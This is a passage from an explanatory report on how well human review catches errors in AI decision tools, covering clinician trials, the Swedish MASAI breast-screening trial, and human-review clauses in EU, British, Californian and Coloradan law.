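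Another group of radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis more often with the list than with a single answer, although the FDA used to worry that a single answer would discourage clinicians from considering other information. The comparison is rough, because the model was wrong about different patients in different formats, and some radiologists might have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it.

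In the skin-disease experiment, Xu and colleagues report that wrong AI predictions had minimal effect on 153 primary care physicians, whatever explanation came with them. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". The result seems more hopeful, but the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

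The physicians also ignored much of the good advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, but the physicians who used it ranked the right diagnosis first on only about 33%. Someone who disregards most suggestions will also resist the wrong ones, without detecting any errors. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, which is the best evidence that expertise helped.

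### Advice with its sources attached

A passage from a guideline or a patient's record may directly contradict the advice, which a heatmap can't do. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians' accuracy improved overall when they used CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources. But they relied more on CORA's recommendations when the citations appeared to support them, even if the recommendations were wrong.

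Wrong recommendations were uncommon in the CORA study, so its estimates of harm are imprecise. The researchers also used ratings of how well the citations supported each recommendation instead of varying the citations, so they can't tell whether apparent support caused the reliance. They propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong recommendations with sources that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic, or with no sources at all. A contradictory source would be like a path through a wall in the maze experiments. A source that merely concerns the same topic would test whether physicians read a citation or are just reassured by it.

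Summaries of patient records are easier to check than recommendations because software can link each statement to the note it came from. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians said that using these links took less effort than searching long notes. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which physicians who often relied on linked summaries worked faster and were no less accurate. These results suggest that links reduce effort, but they don't show how many false statements clinicians would catch.

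Citations also can't show what a summary leaves out. TechTarget describes a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital unit in which 11 physicians received AI-drafted hospital summaries with citations. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) calls the summaries safe and errors rare. Epocrates reports that, among the problems, missing information was more common than made-up content (25% compared with 2%), and that the physicians never reported a citation error.

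Source links let a physician independently check the statements in a summary, but not whether the summary is complete. If a summary omits a pathology result that arrived overnight, a physician could open every link, find every sentence accurate, and still send the patient home without treatment for a cancer. Some of the items missing in the Stanford pilot had likewise arrived after the draft or were stored outside the clinical notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* finds that missing information is the main problem with AI chart review tools and is harder to detect than invented content.

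### Time, skill and checks that nobody makes

A clinician may accept wrong advice because the explanation couldn't expose the error, because they lacked the time or skill to use the explanation, or because they didn't look at it. These causes need different remedies. For example, more time to study a heatmap won't help a physician diagnose pneumonia if the heatmap isn't evidence about pneumonia, and improving a source link won't help a clinician who never opens it.

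Skill clearly helps clinicians catch some errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

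Training people to use AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those given a version with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Physicians who have learned that a model makes mistakes still need some way to find them in a particular answer.

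General suspicion has the same limitation. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. If reviewers accepted and rejected outputs at these rates for a system that is right 90% of the time, about 6% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, compared with 10% without review.

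Lack of time is harder to assess, because these trials did not compare clinicians who had more time with clinicians who had less. It can't explain the heart-sound results, since participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. It could matter more during a consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), but physicians who never saw the AI's suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The AI may have caused fewer than a third of those 29 errors, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

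Few of these trials show whether clinicians who accepted wrong advice had checked it and missed the error or hadn't checked it at all. Researchers could find out by asking those clinicians to look at the case again, with the explanation or source open and no time limit. A clinician who now finds the error either hadn't looked properly or hadn't had time, and a record of what the clinician opened during the trial would help to show which. If the clinician still misses it, an expert could try with the same material. If the expert finds the error, the clinician probably lacked the skill to check the advice. But if even the expert can't find it without redoing the diagnosis, the problem is probably the explanation.

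### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes are good for testing whether an explanation changes what clinicians do, because researchers know the right answer, can assign people at random, and can plant errors without hurting anyone. The trials here are therefore fairly strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians and that heatmaps do little to prevent it.

These experiments are poor evidence about how often wrong advice misleads clinicians in practice, because that depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would knowingly accept. Jabbour's figures imply that if a hospital's predictions came from a mix of the standard and biased models, AI would improve the average performance of clinicians without heatmaps as long as less than about 20% of predictions came from the biased model. With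 heatmaps, the limit would be about 33%.

Average accuracy can also hide harm. A model that overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80 may consistently make their care worse while helping most patients. A hospital that looked only at the model's overall accuracy might see an improvement.

The errors could do more or less damage in practice than in the vignette experiments. A physician treating a real patient can examine them, order another test, ask a colleague or change the treatment if it doesn't work, and has much more reason to be careful than a study volunteer. But the physician may be tired, have other patients waiting, and have used the system for months without seeing it fail. Measuring the net effect requires trials with real patients, such as those in breast screening.

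## Breast screening: dropping the second reader because of trial results

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram so that the second can catch cancers the first missed. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and researchers in southwest Sweden tested whether AI software could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Their trial, MASAI, is the strongest challenge to the view that people should review AI outputs less only where they can check each one. The radiologists had no quick way to check the software's risk scores, yet screening with fewer readings did at least as well as standard double reading.

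### How the software decided who got one reader

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the trial worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms had been taken. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined the number of readers:

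- One radiologist read scans with a score below 10.
- Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10.
- For roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, the two radiologists also had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the scan themselves. They could refer difficult scans to a meeting of two radiologists. If the software failed to score a scan, two people read it as usual.

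At least one radiologist therefore still read every scan. The kind of oversight that the trial relaxed was the number of reviewers.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

Screening can miss a cancer without anyone noticing at the time, so the main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports these results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

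| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, an increase that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.002). The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it, so the new method narrowly passed. At the unfavourable end of the interval, it would cause about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

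The 76 extra cancers found at screening are hard to interpret because the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. If the two groups had about the same number of cancers to begin with, most of the other 65 would either have turned up at a later screening or never have caused harm. Finding and treating harmless cancers is a drawback of screening, but they all count as successes in the table's 80.5%. Hernström and colleagues point out that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and that the number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which contribute most to overdiagnosis, did not rise.

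MASAI removed second readings and gave the remaining radiologists AI help at the same time. The results support replacing two unaided readers with one aided reader for most scans. However, the trial had no group in which two radiologists both used the software, and a second aided reader might have found still more cancers.

### Other studies and current practice

Other programmes have reported similar gains in detection, with mixed effects on recalls. The table compares each AI method with the usual double reading.

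| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls | Radiologists' reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Sweden (MASAI) | 5.0 → 6.4 | +8% | −44% |
| Denmark | 7.0 → 8.2 | −20.5% | −33.5% |
| Spain | 6.3 → 7.3 | +14.8% | −63.6% |
| Aberdeen (partly simulated) | 9.7 → 10.7 | −0.8% | Up to −31% |

The Danish figures come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which also reports that among 463,094 women in Germany, cancers detected rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000, with about as many recalls as before. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that neither the Danish nor the German comparison was randomised, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gain. The panel considers MASAI's fall in interval cancers not significant, but still expects AI-supported reading to have a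 role in screening.

The Spanish researchers went further than MASAI and let the software clear low-risk scans without a human reading them. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), recalls rose too much to meet the study's own standard, mainly in ordinary rather than three-dimensional mammography.

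Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Lund University that many Swedish regions had begun to use AI in screening. One of them, Värmland, has used it since 2022 to give low-risk scans a single reading, according to the software company Sectra's *AI frees up valuable time for radiologists in a Swedish healthcare region*. Värmland began doing this years before MASAI's interval-cancer results were known. Screening services in the Danish capital region and Hungary also use AI, as do some American clinics.

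Britain is running its own trial first. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported the launch of EDITH at 30 sites in November 2026. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to compare ordinary double reading with two alternatives in 660,000 women. In one, AI replaces the second reader, and in the other it sorts scans much as in MASAI. The British government had already written in *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", a claim the trial is meant to test. The first analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled, but it will come before the interval cancers are known, so a health service that acted on it would not yet know what the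 new methods miss.

The savings may also be smaller than a 44% cut suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that reading screening mammograms took up 9% of Norwegian breast radiologists' working time in 2024. Cutting that by 44% would free about 4% of their time.

### Why nobody can check a low score

A radiologist can confirm a low score only by reading the whole scan, but a mark on a suspicious spot is much easier to check. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, timed such checks in Aberdeen, where a different program flagged 1,345 scans that had passed the usual double reading. Radiologists took another look, and in 63% of cases they needed no more than 30 seconds, compared with about a minute for a routine reading. They recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had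 cancer. They dismissed the other flags, most often because an earlier mammogram looked the same. (Some of the dismissed flags may still prove right, since the follow-up for interval cancers takes three years.)

MASAI thus did the opposite of relaxing review wherever checking is easy. It kept the second reader for high scores, which come with marks that a radiologist can check quickly, and dropped the second reader for nearly all the rest.

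The rule makes sense because cancers are rare among scans with low scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran MASAI's version of the software on 117,709 older Norwegian scans with known outcomes. Their figures imply that screening found a cancer, or one appeared within two years, in about one in 16 women with a score of 10 and about one in 500 women with lower scores. Scores below 10 were therefore right 99.8% of the time, but calling every scan healthy would have been right 99.2% of the time. A percentage like that can't show whether one reader is enough, so the MASAI researchers had to compare the outcomes of the two methods.

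### Two ways to judge reliance

Fok and Weld distinguish two standards for judging whether someone was right to rely on an AI system. Under outcome-graded reliance, accepting a right answer is appropriate and accepting a wrong one is not. Under strategy-graded reliance, relying on the AI is appropriate if it could be expected to do better than the person. Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, and ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly.

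Suppose the software gives a woman's scan a score of 4, the only radiologist to read it sees nothing wrong, and the woman finds a lump 14 months later. By the outcome-graded standard, the programme should not have relied on the score. The strategy-graded standard supports relying on it if women like her do at least as well with one reader and AI as with two readers, whether or not anyone could check the score that day. The same reasoning justifies Jain and colleagues' division of work by AI confidence.

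The weakness of the strategy-graded standard is that it can excuse any single error, so the expectation needs good evidence that also fits the case at hand. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. In MASAI, women who have had breast cancer before might be a similar exception. Only 2,173 such women came for their annual screening, and radiologists found ten cancers in the group screened with AI and eight in the group screened without it. Among 113 women with a moderate hereditary risk, they found none in either group. The trial's average is very weak evidence about these women, so a cautious programme could keep two readers for them.

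### What a measured record requires

Breast screening is unusually well suited to this kind of evidence because the radiologists and the software company don't judge their own accuracy. Pathologists decide whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry records the cases that screening missed. Most organisations that use AI have no such registry.

This evidence also requires a great many cases. Even with 106,000 women, MASAI could rule out only a fairly large increase in interval cancers. Ruling out an increase of more than 5% would take roughly four million women, assuming the two methods are equally good. Harm to a small group is even harder to detect. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without. These cancers can be subtle on a mammogram, so the software might miss them, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

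Each individual error must also be tolerable. A missed breast cancer can kill, but two readers miss cancers too (93 in MASAI's control group), so the programme is choosing between two error rates. This reasoning works because one woman's missed cancer doesn't affect anyone else's scan. It would not work for an AI system where a single error could cause a disaster, because nobody could collect a record of such errors first. It is also weaker if a software fault can affect thousands of scans at once.

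### When the software, the scanners or the readers change

Trial results are evidence about the conditions in which they were collected, including the software version. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but clinics could get version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the final results came out.

Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would have given a second reader to 58 of the 737 women with these cancers and taken the second reader away from 11. The update did not improve the scoring of the 200 interval cancers, where 23 moved up to the top score and 24 dropped below it.

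The second reader matters for some of these women. In 23 of the 58 cases that moved up, one of the two original radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. With the older version, each of these women would have had a single reader, with about an even chance of getting the one who saw nothing. (In MASAI, the software's marks might have helped that reader.)

Rerunning old scans is an easy way to test an update, and here it suggests that the new version is better overall. But this test can't show how radiologists will react to the new scores.

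The same version can also behave differently elsewhere. Its developer calibrated it to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10. It gave that score to 10.1% of scans in Norway but only 7.2% in MASAI, the Swedish trial, which meant fewer second readings. MASAI included younger women and used another manufacturer's scanners, and either could be the reason.

In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the scanners during their study because earlier work suggested that such changes could affect the AI, though a hospital can't postpone updates indefinitely. The developer also recommended recalibrating the AI beforehand, but the researchers lacked the time and the approvals. The AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The researchers suggest that the difference could be natural variation or the result of a scanner software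 update before the study began.

Radiologists change as well. In MASAI, radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI than without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more. Greater trust helps while the software works, but the physicians in the heart-sound experiment hardly noticed when their system failed, and a lone reader has no colleague to catch the mistake.

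The MASAI trial can't show whether radiologists lose skill when they read fewer scans. The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which, so any loss of skill would have affected both groups and might not have shown up in the comparison. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 scans a year would read about 2,800 after a 44% cut. If that makes radiologists worse at reading unaided, double reading would be a worse fallback than it was during the trial.

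A programme that drops the second reader therefore has to keep measuring, and one of EDITH's aims is to develop a method for doing so across the country. Interval cancers alone would give too slow a warning. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would have about 88 interval cancers from each year's screening. A 20% increase would add about 18, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and they would take two years to appear. Changes in the share of scans with a top score, or in how often radiologists dismiss the software's marks, would show up within weeks. These changes wouldn't prove that the software was missing cancers, but they would be a reason to bring back the second reader while the programme investigates.

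## Human-review clauses in European, British and American law

Laws on automated decisions rarely require organisations to measure what human review adds, as a breast screening programme can when it counts the cancers found by each method to decide how many readers it needs. Under many of these laws, an organisation's duties depend on whether a person took part in the decision. A lender whose software rejects a loan application by itself may owe the applicant a notice, an explanation and an appeal. The lender may owe far less if an employee looks at the software's score before rejecting the application.

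Such a clause gives organisations a reason to add a person, even one who approves everything, so legislators and courts have to define what counts as human involvement. Most of these laws also require human review after the decision if the person affected requests it. An organisation can avoid this duty and others by having a person review the decision before it is made.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

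Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone credit or a job can qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human review it.

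Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer cannot escape Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had closed some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber's employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

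The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended Article 22 further in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the bank generally would not know how the score was calculated.

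After this judgment, Article 22 can cover a score even if a bank employee makes the final decision. But it is hard to tell how strongly a lender draws on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. This could happen because employees simply follow the score, or because they examine each application and usually agree with an accurate score. A lender could find out which by having employees decide a sample of applications before they see the scores.

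In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what an organisation must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain, in terms the customer can understand, how it used her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

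Suppose the company tells the customer that it counted three unpaid bills and that she would have passed with none. If she has receipts for all three, she can prove the data wrong in minutes. But if the bills are unpaid, she has no way to check whether three unpaid bills make someone a bad risk for a €10 contract.

### Overseers under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

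These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since a warning about wrong alerts did little to help the students in the prescribing experiment.

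Human review can also take a system out of the high-risk class. For example, software that looks for departures from an organisation's earlier decisions may fall outside that class if it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches passers-by with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Comparing two photographs takes much less work than searching a list of 10,000 faces, so a match is one of the few outputs covered by these laws that take a reviewer less work to check than to redo. However, the check can't reveal a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise. People also make mistakes when they compare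 photographs of strangers.

The value of the second reviewer depends on whether the two judge independently. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer would catch 80 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four false matches get past both. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, 20 do. The AI Act requires separate verification, but its preamble suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. Such a log can record two confirmations even if one reviewer never examined the match.

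EU or national law can also lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider two verifications disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. The general restriction now mainly protects sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. With other data, organisations have much more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they have to inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. British law therefore requires human involvement before a decision in fewer cases and relies more on review afterwards.

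Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The act doesn't specify what the person must know, how long they must have or what else they must read. Anyone applying the test has to consider how much the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define certain kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. This lets the law adapt to new systems, but a future government could also count a very brief review as meaningful.

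### California's three-part test

New rules in California and Colorado take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them for privacy professionals. California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law, which covers companies with annual revenue above roughly $28 million and some smaller companies that handle a lot of personal data. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the company uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

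Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A company that meets all three conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

If it doesn't meet them, it must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how the system processed their data. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools used in hiring or admission decisions solely to assess someone's ability to perform, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

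### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's act covers more decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the governor signed the act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026, replacing a broader law from 2024. The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about a job, a home, a loan or certain other services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

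Nobody can directly observe how much a score influenced a recruiter, so Colorado had to decide what would count as evidence. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of a rule, both of which presumed influence if the decision-maker had reviewed a score about the person and the decision agreed with it. Under the first, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the recruiter had recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under the second, the employer had to show that the recruiter had independently reviewed other substantial information and had the authority and knowledge to decide.

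The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. The rules presume that a system influenced a decision if it produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. Evidence against the presumption includes an independent review of substantial other information, enough time for that review, and a decision-maker with the necessary authority and expertise. The adopted rule is closer to the second version but adds the reference to time.

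In the rules' hiring example, a manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores still faces the presumption, but can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

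The evidence that the adopted rule calls for shows only that a manager could have decided independently. A manager can read every work sample and still decide by the score. A judgement recorded before the manager sees the score is better evidence, because it shows what the manager would have decided without it. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't protect participants from the system's influence, but a record of their first judgements would have revealed it.

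Staney points to another item on the list of evidence, a decision that went against the output. One such decision is good evidence that the score didn't determine that outcome. But giving recruiters a general target for such decisions would be harmful, because overruling an accurate system at random only adds mistakes.

The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for administrative processing. This exclusion may underestimate the tools' influence. If a summary leaves out a candidate's most relevant job, a recruiter who reads only the summary may reject the candidate without seeing a score.

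### Enforcement in Colorado

It isn't clear how soon the Colorado rules will have force. Staney points out that they have been adopted but are not yet final, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also reports the suspension, but describes xAI's suit, filed in April, as a challenge to the earlier law. The order's effect on the new act could therefore be disputed.

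Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Department of Law has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the department. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and for a narrower presumption.

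### One rejected job application

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 million uses software to score 300 applications for an accounting job from 0 to 100. The software misreads the dates in one applicant's employment history and counts two years of experience instead of eight. She scores 41, and the company rejects her. Her rights depend on which state's rules apply and on what the recruiter did.

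If a recruiter in California rejects everyone the software scores below 60 without reading further, the software has replaced human decision-making, and the company must have given notice before using it. The applicant can ask how the software processed her data and what it produced, and may discover that it got her dates wrong. But the company need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Software can be accurate on average and still misread one person's dates. The applicant could therefore know exactly what went wrong and still have no right under these rules to a human review.

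In Colorado, the company has no independent review it could use to rebut the presumption. It has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required it to give her the specific reasons and her score. She can then correct the dates and ask for a human review. According to Staney, the company has 10 days to confirm her request and 45 to complete the review.

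The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not accept the score by default. The applicant could send letters from former employers, and the reviewer could add up the years in a minute or two. The applicant can't demand a higher score, because the right to correction covers inaccurate data but not predictions or scores. The company has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a review.

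**The recruiter reads each application next to its score.** In California, a recruiter who understands the scores, considers the rest of the application and can overrule the software meets the three-part test. The applicant then has none of the rights described above, even if the recruiter also misses the wrong dates. The test, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, sets no minimum review time. At one minute per application, the recruiter would finish all 300 in five hours.

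Colorado law presumes that the score mattered because the recruiter has seen it. The company would have to show that one minute was enough time for an independent review by someone with the right expertise. If it could, the applicant would have no right to a disclosure or a review under the act. If it couldn't, she would have the same rights as when nobody read her application.

But the company makes this judgement first, and an applicant who receives no disclosure may never learn that software scored her. She can't sue under the act, so the presumption will matter mainly when the attorney general investigates or when a cautious company treats its software as covered.

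### Demands on the reviewer and on the output

The clauses differ most in how precisely they describe the reviewer.

| Clause | Competence | Time | Authority | Other information | Checkable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | All relevant data | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not required, but overseers must be able to interpret the output |
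| Britain's 2025 act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not required |
| California's test | Ability to interpret and use the output | Not mentioned | Yes | Any other relevant information | Not required |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Subject expertise | As much as is reasonably necessary | Yes | Substantial information besides the output | Not required |
| Colorado, review after a rejection | Training | Review complete within 45 days | Yes | Primary evidence | Not required, but reviewers must know the main factors |

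None of these clauses requires an independently checkable output. The American exemption for medical software comes closer, because it requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Colorado's reviewers must be able to learn the main factors behind a score, but those factors, like the highlighted words in the film reviews, don't show whether the score is right.

To make review effective, the laws instead specify a capable reviewer with access to the evidence. Such a reviewer can decide well, but mostly by redoing the work. A recruiter who independently assesses 300 applications needs about as long with the scores as without them. Staney observes that employers bought these tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster, and that this speed now counts against them. An employer that complies fully loses most of the time saved. The alternative is to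 keep reviews quick and hope that a brief look counts as review.

Software that is easier to check would reduce this conflict for part of the decision. A tool could list each requirement of the job next to the passage in the application that meets it. If it wrongly listed the applicant as having only two years of experience but showed the dates it had used, a recruiter could spot the error in seconds. The recruiter still couldn't check a prediction that one qualified accountant would do better than another, and that prediction is usually what an employer most wants from a score.

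### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule an algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that they all depend on abilities people mostly lack, such as judging an algorithm's accuracy and knowing when to overrule it.

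He also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide who gets a benefit may adopt it once an official has to approve each decision. The official's presence makes the algorithm seem safe without making it more accurate. When it fails, the agency and the software company can blame the official, who had little chance of preventing the failure.

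Green would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The Swedish breast screening trial produced evidence of this kind, but Green also wants a democratic decision about whether to use the algorithm. None of the clauses in the table makes an organisation's duties depend on how many errors its reviewers catch.

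An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first part of Green's argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes how 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own biases still affected their decisions.

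In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. The result is useful evidence about Article 14 because the participants belonged to the professions the article will affect. But they made their decisions in an experiment, and the finding concerns discrimination, which is unusually hard to notice in a single case.

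Suppose a system recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten of each will find about three men and two women recommended, a difference that often arises by chance. An employer that looks at 1,000 of each will find about 300 men and 200 women recommended, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The employer or a regulator can therefore detect discrimination that even a careful recruiter may miss. Laws that assign this task to individual reviewers give it to people who see too few cases to do it reliably.

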